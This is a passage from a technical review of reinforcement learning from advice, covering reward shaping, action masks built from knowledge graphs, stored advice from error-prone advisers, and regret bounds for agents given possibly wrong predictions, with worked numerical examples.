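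The two methods that affected only the choice of action again performed best and were the least sensitive to the weight. Adding approval to the Q-values for both choosing actions and updating came next. Adding it to the reward came last, and in the pole task it made no significant difference even at its best weight. Knox and Stone concluded that advice works better the more directly it affects the choice of action and the less it interferes with the updates. But their reward method added the approval directly to the reward, so its poor results aren't evidence against potential-based shaping.

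The 2012 study also let the trainer step in while the agent was learning from the task's reward. Because the trainer could return at any time, the weight on the trainer's approval depends on recent training rather than a fixed schedule. Each feature of the state and action has a trace between 0 and 1, which rises when the trainer is training the agent in similar situations and decays otherwise. The weight is a constant multiplied by the average trace of the active features. If two features are equally active, with traces of 1 and 0.2, the weight is 60% of its maximum.

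Training from the first episode helped most, but training that began after 20 or 25 episodes also helped. Even the weakest late-trained group earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa in the pole task. The experiment had only three runs per condition, too few to establish statistical significance.

### One set of facts, three ways to use it

Approval ranks actions, while other knowledge describes how the task works. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) supplied this second kind of knowledge in a knowledge graph, a collection of statements like (key, opens, door). Three of the facts were critical: the agent can pick up the key, the key opens the door, and the door blocks the way to the goal.

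The main agent learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, for 120,000 steps. It received the graph in one of three ways:

- As extra observations, which indicated for example whether the agent was carrying a key.
- As an action mask on picking things up and operating things. It removed "pick up" if the graph listed things the agent could pick up but the object in front of it wasn't among them.
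- As a shaping potential, with 1 point for carrying the key, 2 for seeing an open door and 1 for seeing the goal, all multiplied by 0.5.

Each observation and each part of the potential counted only if the graph contained the matching fact.

Syed first compared a correct graph with a shuffled one, which had the same number of facts but paired the wrong things, such as "the agent can pick up the door". The table shows the area under the learning curve in a small DoorKey room, and how many of 30 runs solved the task with the correct graph:

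| Advice | Correct graph | Shuffled graph | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | – | 21 |
| Shaping | 0.65 | 0.45 | 29 |
| Mask | 0.69 | 0.34 | 26 |

Agents given extra observations scored 0.43 with the correct graph, and shuffling the graph did not affect their score. Shaping and masking lost most or all of their gain when the facts were wrong, so that gain came from the graph's content and not simply from having more rewards or fewer actions.

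The next table shows the area under the curve in six MiniGrid tasks, averaged over ten runs. The first two tasks contain no keys or doors.

| Task | Mask | Shaping | Observations | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Room with lava | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| DoorKey, 5 by 5 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| DoorKey, 6 by 6 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
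| Unlock a door | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Corridor with a key | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The facts made little difference where they were irrelevant. In the other four tasks, the mask helped most and shaping came second. The extra observations did little because they mostly repeated what the agent could already see. A neural network that read the whole graph and trained along with the agent raised the area in the smaller DoorKey room from 0.37 to 0.585, but this gain wasn't statistically significant with ten runs. In the larger room, an agent with such a network still learned almost nothing.

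### Why a wrong mask was worse than no advice

The ranking changed when the graph was faulty. Syed removed or corrupted some of the critical facts. Corrupting a fact meant replacing its last item with a random one, as in (key, opens, green). The last two columns below come from a separate check in which the agent acted randomly. They show how many actions the mask removed, and how often it blocked a needed action when the agent was in front of the key or had brought the key to the door.

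| Critical facts in the graph | Area with shaping | Area with mask | Actions removed | Needed actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | 0.66 | 0.75 | 26.2% | 0% |
| 2 correct | 0.52 | 0.34 | 21.9% | 28.6% |
| 1 correct | 0.53 | 0.27 | 17.8% | 53.3% |
| None | 0.36 | 0.00 | 14.3% | 81.6% |
| 3 corrupted | 0.42 | 0.00 | 13.4% | 81.6% |

Without advice, the area was 0.39. The corrupted mask removed about half as many actions as the correct one, but it removed the wrong ones. Suppose the graph still lists a ball as something the agent can pick up but no longer lists the key. The mask then removes "pick up" whenever the agent faces the key, in every episode, so the agent never gets the key and more training can't help. The agent needs both the key and the open door, so blocking either step makes the task impossible.

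With the wrong graph, performance with shaping fell to the level of no advice. Syed attributes this to the guarantee that potential-based rewards preserve the best policy. A simpler reason is that a corrupted fact no longer matched its part of the potential, so that part was 0. The wrong graph mostly removed the shaping reward instead of rewarding the wrong behaviour. The experiment shows that shaping tolerates missing facts, but it hardly tests a misleading potential, such as one that rewards the agent for moving away from the key.

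When a fact is missing from the graph, shaping adds no reward, but this mask forbids the action if the graph contains another fact of the same kind. A mask that removed only the actions the graph explicitly ruled out wouldn't block useful actions because of missing facts, though it would also remove fewer useless ones. Syed notes that other masking rules may be less brittle.

Syed also tried a soft mask, which lowers the scores of the removed actions but leaves them possible. With one correct fact, the success rate was 47%, compared with 30% for the hard mask, and with two it was 67%, compared with 45%. With all three facts, the soft mask did worse than the hard mask. Its success rate was 89% rather than 100%, and its area under the curve was 0.52 rather than 0.77, because the agent wasted time on useless actions. With corrupted facts, the soft mask succeeded only 10% of the time. An agent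 that rarely tries to pick up the key, and gets no reward when it does, has little chance of learning to ignore the mask. Syed used only one size of penalty, and a smaller one might have worked better here.

### How shaping can fail without changing the best policy

Syed repeated the DoorKey experiment with a Q-learning agent that kept its values in a table. The mask raised the area from 0.26 to 0.38. Shaping lowered it to 0.13, and the agent with shaping solved the task 3% of the time, compared with 37% without advice. When Syed cut the scale of the shaping rewards from 0.5 to 0.1, the area recovered to 0.32, close to the 0.30 without shaping in that test, but the final success rate was 0%, compared with 53% without shaping. The agents probably reached the goal while they were still exploring at random, then stopped reaching it once they relied on their Q-values.

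According to Syed, this happens because the shaping rewards are large and frequent compared with the task's reward, and the table can't handle the resulting noise. PPO averages over batches of experience and rescales its advantages, so the noise affects it less.

Another possible explanation is that the potential is far too high in some states. By Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping a table-based agent is equivalent to adding the potential to its starting values. When the agent carries the key and can see both the open door and the goal, the potential is 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2, although the task's reward never exceeds 1. If the next move reaches the goal for a reward of 0.9, the shaped reward is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, while a move that changes nothing has a shaped reward of 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02.

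Reaching the goal remains the best choice despite its negative reward, as in the earlier DoorKey example with potentials of 1 and 2, but the agent has to discover this. With Syed's learning rate of 0.1 and values that start at 0, one success lowers the value of the final move to −0.11, while wasting a move lowers the value of that wasted move to only −0.002. The agent has to update each useless action more than 50 times before the final move looks better again, and the next success then lowers the final move's value further.

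The potential can also fall when the agent makes progress. In front of the open door, an agent with the key has a potential of 1.5. Once it walks through, the door may be out of view, and if the goal isn't visible yet, the potential drops to 0.5. This correct step earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 1.5, or about −1. At the smaller scale the penalty is about −0.2, so the agent may still keep standing in front of the door. This could explain why reducing the scale didn't help.

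None of this contradicts the theorem, which is about which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it. The proof also assumes that the agent knows its true state, but Syed's agent saw only part of the room, so two squares that looked alike shared one row of the table.

### A null result with patient records

To see whether the results carry over to a real problem, Syed used records of 16,912 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the agent chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died. The agent learned only from the records, and the knowledge graph came from a medical database.

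The resulting policies had estimated values of 8.83 without the graph, 8.79 with it as extra observations and 8.87 with it as shaping. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.28 on each figure. In a single early run, shaping appeared to help and observations appeared to hurt, but neither effect held up when the experiment was repeated. Two of the five medical concepts that the methods relied on had no connections in the graph, so the advice was incomplete. Syed didn't test a mask, because building a clinically valid one would be a large project. The results are not evidence for or against using such graphs in medicine.

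The main experiments have limits too. They used small grid worlds, one masking rule and facts that were wrong independently of each other. A real database might instead lose every fact of one kind. The three methods didn't receive exactly the same knowledge, because the potential included Syed's judgement that an open door is worth twice as much as a key, and the graph doesn't contain that judgement.

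### "On a ladder, go up"

Even advice that sounds right in every situation it covers can do harm. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. The agent sees the game as a list of facts, such as "on a ladder" or "left of a ladder". In a version with no enemies, it learned to play almost perfectly without advice. When the researchers raised the Q-value of going up whenever the agent was on a ladder, it began to climb down so it could climb up again.

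Their rule for advised actions shows how this can happen. After an ordinary update, the rule raises the advised action's Q-value, if necessary, until it is at least a margin δ above every other action. Suppose climbing down leads to another part of the ladder, where going up is worth the same, and neither move earns a reward. Then

Q(down) = γ Q(up) and Q(up) = Q(down) + δ,

which gives Q(up) = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a margin of only 0.1, going up is worth 1, even though the agent has earned nothing. The same error makes any move that leads back to the ladder look valuable.

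The measured harm was smaller than this story suggests. GPT-5 wrote rules of good play, and the researchers counted how many each agent's policy followed. In the version without enemies, the agents given no advice, only the ladder rule, or only extra rewards followed all three of these rules. The agent given both the ladder rule and extra rewards broke one.

Golivand and colleagues then let the agent ask for advice. After each round of training, it played some test games and found the state where its policy was most uncertain, with action probabilities closest to equal. An expert recommended an action for that state and could also name the facts that mattered. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the expert might recommend moving up and name only "oxygen is low", so the advice also applied when different divers were nearby. The agent followed stored advice with a certain probability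 and otherwise used its own Q-values.

The agent could ask three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. The table shows the percentage of GPT-5's rules that it followed:

| Advice | Kangaroo with a monkey | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| Ladder rule from the start | 25% | not tested |
| Requested, action only | 75% | 44% |
| Requested, with the facts that mattered | 100% | 75% |

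The agents also scored higher with requested advice, and naming the facts raised the average reward in Seaquest from 40 to 110. But the requested advice differed from the ladder rule in content as well as timing. Agents that requested advice received up to three answers about states where they were struggling, while the ladder rule was a single piece of unrequested advice. A fairer test would give the same recommendations to one agent at the start and to another on request. The games were also simplified, and the expert's answers were meant to be correct.

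### Advisers who make mistakes

Wrong advice does more damage if the agent stores it. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) studies agents that keep each recommendation and reuse it in similar situations. A trained network gave the advice, half of the time. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, an agent that reused advice only in identical states never had a chance to reuse any. An older method, which sorted states into only two groups, reused advice about 142,000 times.

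Liang and Cruz's method compares the agent's last 16 states with those stored alongside earlier advice, then combines the advice from the five closest matches. Agents using it learned faster early in training than those using the alternatives, though some of this gain may have come from the comparison network, which had already learned from the adviser's actions. In a pole-balancing task with continuous actions, the stored advice later lowered the agent's reward. When the method accepted looser matches, the agent in the Ant task improved faster at first but never settled on a good policy.

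When the adviser was right only 90% of the time, all the methods remained sensitive to its errors. The new method finds advice from similar situations but cannot judge whether that advice was good. Its sensitivity may also depend on how it combines recommendations. In tasks with separate actions, such as left and right, the agent takes a majority vote. If each of five recommendations is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 99% of the time. In Ant, actions are continuous, so the agent averages the recommendations, and one bad recommendation in five shifts the result by a fifth of its error. The agent rejects the average only if the five disagree too much.

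People are also inconsistent. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so the same action might earn approval early on and nothing later. TAMER therefore keeps updating its model as new signals arrive. *GAINS* (2026) deals with people who take over from a robot to correct it. The timing of these corrections is erratic because operators get tired and robots move fast, so nearly identical situations can lead to different outcomes. The method learns a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of a single average, and uses it to explore cautiously.

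*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) points out that experts may also have to advise on matters outside their own field. Its method lets them mark advice as uncertain, for example by calling a square "likely not beneficial", much as Dagenais and David did in Frozen Lake. This helps only if people recognise when they are unsure.

The simulated mistakes in these experiments are probably easier to handle than human ones, because people tend to repeat theirs. An agent that reuses advice in similar situations could then find the same wrong recommendation five times, and a majority vote would select it.

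## What can be proved about learning from advice that may be wrong?

A theorem can cover every task of a certain type and every possible mistake in the advice, whereas an experiment tests only a few of each. Some guarantees cover only the final policy. For example, an agent given temporal-logic advice eventually finds a good policy even if the advice is bad. A designer also wants to know how much good advice can help during learning and how much bad advice can hurt.

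### Regret and the two aims

The usual measure of this cost is regret, the total reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. If the agent uses policy πₖ in episode k, and V is the expected total reward from the starting state s₁, then

Regret = Σ [ V*(s₁) − V^πₖ(s₁) ],

where V* belongs to the best policy. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per episode. An agent that earns 0 in its first 100 episodes, 0.8 in the next 100 and 1 from then on has a regret of 100 + 20 = 120. If regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps T, the agent never stops losing reward. If it grows like √T, 100 times as many steps bring only 10 times the regret, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

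Computer scientists have studied unreliable predictions in simpler problems, such as caching and scheduling, and their terms apply here too. An algorithm is consistent if it performs almost as well as possible when predictions are perfect, and robust if its losses stay limited when they are wrong. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds smoothness, which means performance declines gradually as predictions get worse. In some problems, the best trade-offs between consistency and robustness are brittle, so a small error can eliminate the benefit of the predictions.

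### Three arms and three sets of predictions

*Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) studies an agent that starts with a prediction of every Q-value under the best policy. The predictions could come from a simulator or an earlier, similar task. The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, which has one state and several actions, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward, and the agent tries to find the arm with the highest average.

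Suppose the true averages of three arms are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The agent takes the arm with the highest prediction, but corrects the predictions as it learns. After N tries of an arm, its true average very probably lies within

√(2 log(1/δ) / N)

of the average reward seen so far, where δ is a small probability of error. If the prediction lies outside this range, the agent moves it to the nearest end. With Golowich and Moitra's choice of δ and 10,000 steps, the margin is about 6.25/√N. For simplicity, assume that the averages the agent sees match the true ones.

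With predictions of 0.4, 0.75 and 0.6, the agent immediately chooses the second arm and loses nothing, even though the prediction for that arm is slightly too high.

With predictions of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, the agent starts with the first arm. After about 625 tries, the margin is 0.25, so the first arm's average can't plausibly be above 0.75, and the agent switches to the second arm. Each of those tries lost 0.2, for a total loss of 125.

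With predictions of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the agent takes the third arm. That arm's average is 0.6, so nothing the agent experiences contradicts the prediction. It never tries the second arm or discovers that 0.2 was wrong. It loses 0.1 at every step, or 1,000 over the first 10,000 steps.

Underrating the best action is therefore worse than overrating a poor one. The agent tries an overrated action, as it does with optimistic starting values, so experience can correct the mistake.

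Which predictions are wrong matters more than how many. Suppose one arm has an average reward of 1 and all the others have a slightly lower average. If the predictions give the lower value for every arm, only one of them is wrong, but they don't show which arm is best. Golowich and Moitra point out that no algorithm can use them to improve on learning without predictions. If the only wrong prediction is for a poor arm, the agent only has to rule out that arm.

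### Paying for protection

Golowich and Moitra protect the agent from the third set of predictions by making it ignore them for the first λT steps, where λ is between 0 and 1. During these steps, the agent takes the arm whose average reward could plausibly be highest.

In the example, the exploration must continue until the agent is confident that the second arm pays more than 0.6. This requires about 3,900 tries of that arm and 5,300 steps in total, so λ has to be about 0.53. The table shows the loss over 10,000 steps:

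| Predictions | Without exploration | With 5,300 steps of exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.75, 0.6 | 0 | 184 |
| 0.9, 0.75, 0.6 | 125 | 223 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 | 1,000 | 184 |

An agent with no predictions that explored in the same way for all 10,000 steps would lose about 244. The protection removes most of the benefit of good predictions and most of the harm of the worst ones. An agent that stopped exploring after 1,000 steps would go back to the third arm and stay there. Protection takes up a smaller share of a longer task. Over a million steps, the agent would need to explore for about 7,800, or less than 1%.

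The general bounds for A arms show the same trade-off. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they are

- √(GT) + √(λAT) if the predictions don't underrate the best arm;
- √(AT/λ) for any predictions at all.

G is the number of poor arms whose predictions are at least as high as the best arm's true average. The usual bound without predictions is √(AT). With λ = 0.01, the second term of the first bound is a tenth of √(AT), but the bound for bad predictions is ten times √(AT).

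### From one state to many

In a task with many states, Golowich and Moitra's condition is that the predictions never underrate the best action:

Q̃(s, a*) ≥ Q*(s, a*) in every state s, at every step,

where Q̃ is the prediction, Q* the true value and a* the best action. If the predictions underrate the best action by at most ε, the bound grows by a term proportional to ε, so small violations do limited harm.

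The regret then depends on a set F of misleading state-action pairs. A pair belongs to F if the action is poor but its prediction is at least as high as the best value available in that state. Overrated best actions also count, since an inflated value in one state can make the actions that lead there look too good. For an agent that trusts the predictions from the start, the bound is about √(H⁵T|F|), where H is the number of steps in an episode. A comparable bound without predictions is √(H⁵SAT), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 entries in F, the predictions reduce the bound by a factor of 10. (Strictly, F counts a pair once for each step of the episode at which it misleads.)

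Again, λ controls the protection against wrong predictions, but each state now has its own exploration phase, which ends when the agent knows enough about that state. For arbitrary predictions, the bound is √(SATH¹⁰/λ), while the best known bound for ordinary learning is √(SATH²). With 20 steps per episode, the first bound is at least 160,000 times as large as the second. Golowich and Moitra didn't try to reduce the dependence on H, so the actual loss could be much smaller, but a designer can't use the theorem to predict it for a long task.

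### Can the agent check the advice first?

Another approach would be to test the predictions before deciding whether to use them. *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs with Predictions on Transition Matrices* (Lyu, Jiang and Cheung, 2025) shows that the test can take about as many samples as learning from scratch. In the paper, the predictions are about where each action leads. The agent can sample any action in any state and must find a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

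Without predictions, this takes about N/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, where N is the number of state-action pairs. Lyu and colleagues proved that an agent can't guarantee success on every task with fewer samples if it doesn't know how accurate its predictions are. Their proof uses pairs of tasks that are almost identical but have different best policies. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the probabilities in the two tasks differ by only about 0.001. Even if the predictions match the first task exactly, the agent still has to rule out the second, which takes roughly as many samples as learning without predictions.

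Golowich and Moitra's agent can still gain from correct predictions because it never has to prove that they are correct, but its possible loss is larger if they are wrong.

Lyu and colleagues also designed an algorithm that needs fewer samples when the predictions are accurate, and it doesn't need to know how accurate they are. When the predictions are bad, its bound is no worse than the previous best for the same family of algorithms, but the best methods without advice have a stronger bound. By the paper's formulas, accurate predictions give the algorithm a better bound than those methods only if each state has more than 1/(1 − γ) actions, which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

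Noise can also keep an agent from benefiting from accurate predictions. *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity* (Wang, Barik and Tan, 2026) studies a simpler problem with no states, where the agent chooses a point and sees only the resulting loss. The predictions describe how the loss changes around that point. The agent cannot avoid regret of order √T even if the predictions are nearly perfect on average, because its own estimates of these changes are so noisy.

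### Staying close to a safe baseline

Sometimes the designer already has a controller that is mediocre but reliable. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) combines such a baseline with a learned adviser that may be better or much worse. At each step, the agent takes the action closest to the adviser's that is still within a distance R of the baseline's. If the baseline would steer 10 degrees, the adviser recommends 30 and R is 5, the agent steers 15.

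If the adviser only names an action, the agent can set R to a fixed share of the difference between its own action and the recommended one. With a share of a quarter, it again steers 15 degrees. Because the share never changes, the agent ignores three quarters of the recommended change even if the adviser is perfect, and follows a quarter of it even if the adviser is terrible. Li and colleagues proved that no choice of share lets this procedure avoid the trade-off. The theorem covers only their procedure, so another way of using the same recommendations might do better.

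An adviser that also predicts future costs is easier to check. Suppose it predicts a total remaining cost of 10 for the action the agent takes. The step costs 1, so 9 should remain, but the adviser now predicts 12. Its error is 1 + 12 − 10 = 3. The agent adds up these errors and reduces R by, say, 2 degrees per unit of error, so it may now move 14 degrees from the baseline instead of 20. Once the errors add up to 10, R is 0 and the agent follows the baseline exactly.

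With a suitable rate of reduction, the agent performs as well as possible when the predictions are perfect. Otherwise, its cost relative to the best possible exceeds the baseline's guarantee only by an amount that shrinks as the task gets longer. This works because the agent can check the predicted costs at every step, whereas a recommendation alone gives it nothing to compare with the outcome.

The proof assumes that the baseline recovers from small deviations, so their effects fade over time. A trapdoor would violate this assumption, since one wrong step can't be undone. The agent also only combines two existing policies, while the earlier algorithms learn a new one.

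### Shortening the planning horizon

A guess at the value of each state can also reduce how far ahead the agent has to look. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021), the agent learns from a modified reward and a smaller discount factor:

reward: r + (1 − m)γh(s′); discount factor: mγ.

Here h is the guess, called a heuristic, and m is between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ corresponds to looking about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, this is 100 steps, but setting m = 0.9 reduces this to about 9. The heuristic stands in for the rewards beyond that point. During training, m rises towards 1, which restores the original task.

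Potential-based shaping uses the same kind of guess but keeps the original discount factor. Even with a perfect potential, the learning algorithm still estimates rewards far into the future, because it has no signal that looking one step ahead would be enough.

The heuristic has to rank states correctly, but its absolute level doesn't matter. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten states. A small reward lies a short way to the left, while the better route to the right begins with a penalty. A heuristic taken from a policy that goes left misleads the agent. One taken from a policy that moves at random works well because its values rise and fall in the same places as the true ones. It works even though the random policy earns less from the starting state than the policy that goes left.

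Cheng and colleagues also recommend pessimistic heuristics, which never overrate a state. The apparent conflict with Golowich and Moitra comes from how the two agents use their guesses. Golowich and Moitra's agent lowers an overrated prediction once it has tried the action. In the heuristic method, the guess is part of the reward, so an overrated state keeps attracting the agent until m gets close to 1. However, the error bound also grows when the heuristic is too low along the best route.

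Unlike most of the work in this section, the method was designed for neural networks, and Cheng and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with 30 runs per task. In a reaching task with a sparse reward, they based the heuristic on the distance to the target. The agent learned much faster than agents with no heuristic or with potential-based shaping, both of which struggled. In four other tasks, they used heuristics learned from earlier data. The agent usually learned faster in these too, but the gain was small in one task, and the agent may have settled on a worse policy in another. Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping.

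The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Cheng and colleagues tuned two extra settings for it after tuning the ordinary agent. In a hopping task, the best schedule kept m near 0.95 throughout training. The agent therefore never fully returned to the original task, although the guarantee of an unbiased final policy requires it to.

### When shaping reduces the number of samples

The standard theorem about potential-based shaping shows that it is safe but doesn't show that it helps. Bahrpeyma describes an early analysis of the benefit, in which Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong (2003) measured the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. If shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the size of the whole task.

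*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for an algorithm that explores by giving bonuses to rarely tried actions. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) of each state's value and a factor β such that the true value never exceeds βṼ(s). The agent caps its value estimates at this limit and gives smaller exploration bonuses where the guess is low.

Suppose the agent stands at a junction where the best route, to the right, is worth 10, and the corridor on the left has a guessed value of 3. With β = 2, the corridor can't be worth more than 6, so the agent stops going left after a few tries and never has to explore the states it could reach only through that corridor. With β = 4, the limit is 12, so the agent can't rule the corridor out from the guess alone.

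The main term of the regret bound then depends on the number of states that remain, which may be a small part of the task. Golowich and Moitra's bound can't always shrink this much, because F contains at least one entry per state if their predictions overrate the best action in every state. But Gupta and colleagues' condition also requires that guesses not be too low. If the guess for the right-hand route were 4 and β were 2, the agent would value a route worth 10 at no more than 8 and might abandon it.

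In the maze experiments, shaping helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could rule out the other half. Shaping helped less when there was only one way to go. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but very large values slowed learning. Capping the estimates usually helped more than changing the bonuses. The experimenters made the guesses by multiplying the true values by random factors, so the guesses were much better than most designers could supply.

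Shaping and exploration bonuses can also work together. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a chain whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. With only the sparse reward, the number of samples grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ¹. An exploration bonus reduces it to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and adding a shaping reward reduces it further, to at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. If n₁ and n₂ are both 20, these figures are about a million, 840 and 42.

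### How far this is from deep networks

The theorems of Golowich and Moitra, Lyu, and Gupta all assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. In Golowich and Moitra's work and in Gupta's, the agent also counts how often it has tried each action in each state. An agent that learns from camera images may never see exactly the same image twice. Its counts would stay at 0 or 1, so the margins would never shrink and experience could never correct a prediction.

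A neural network can generalise between similar images, but training it on familiar states can also change the values it predicts for actions the agent has never tried, as Rashid and colleagues' work on optimism showed. Predictions that satisfy Golowich and Moitra's condition at the start may therefore violate it later, even if nobody gave the agent bad advice.

According to Bahrpeyma, the theorems about shaping mostly do not cover neural networks, updates based on other estimates, or the reuse of stored experience. Deep Q-learning normally combines all three. Müller and Kudenko's experiments show that this gap matters in practice. Adding a constant to the potential does not change the best policy, but it had a large effect on learning in their experiments.

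The lesson about underrating may still apply, because it depends on what the agent tries, not on how it stores values. For example, Syed's faulty action mask had the same effect as an extremely low prediction for picking up the key.
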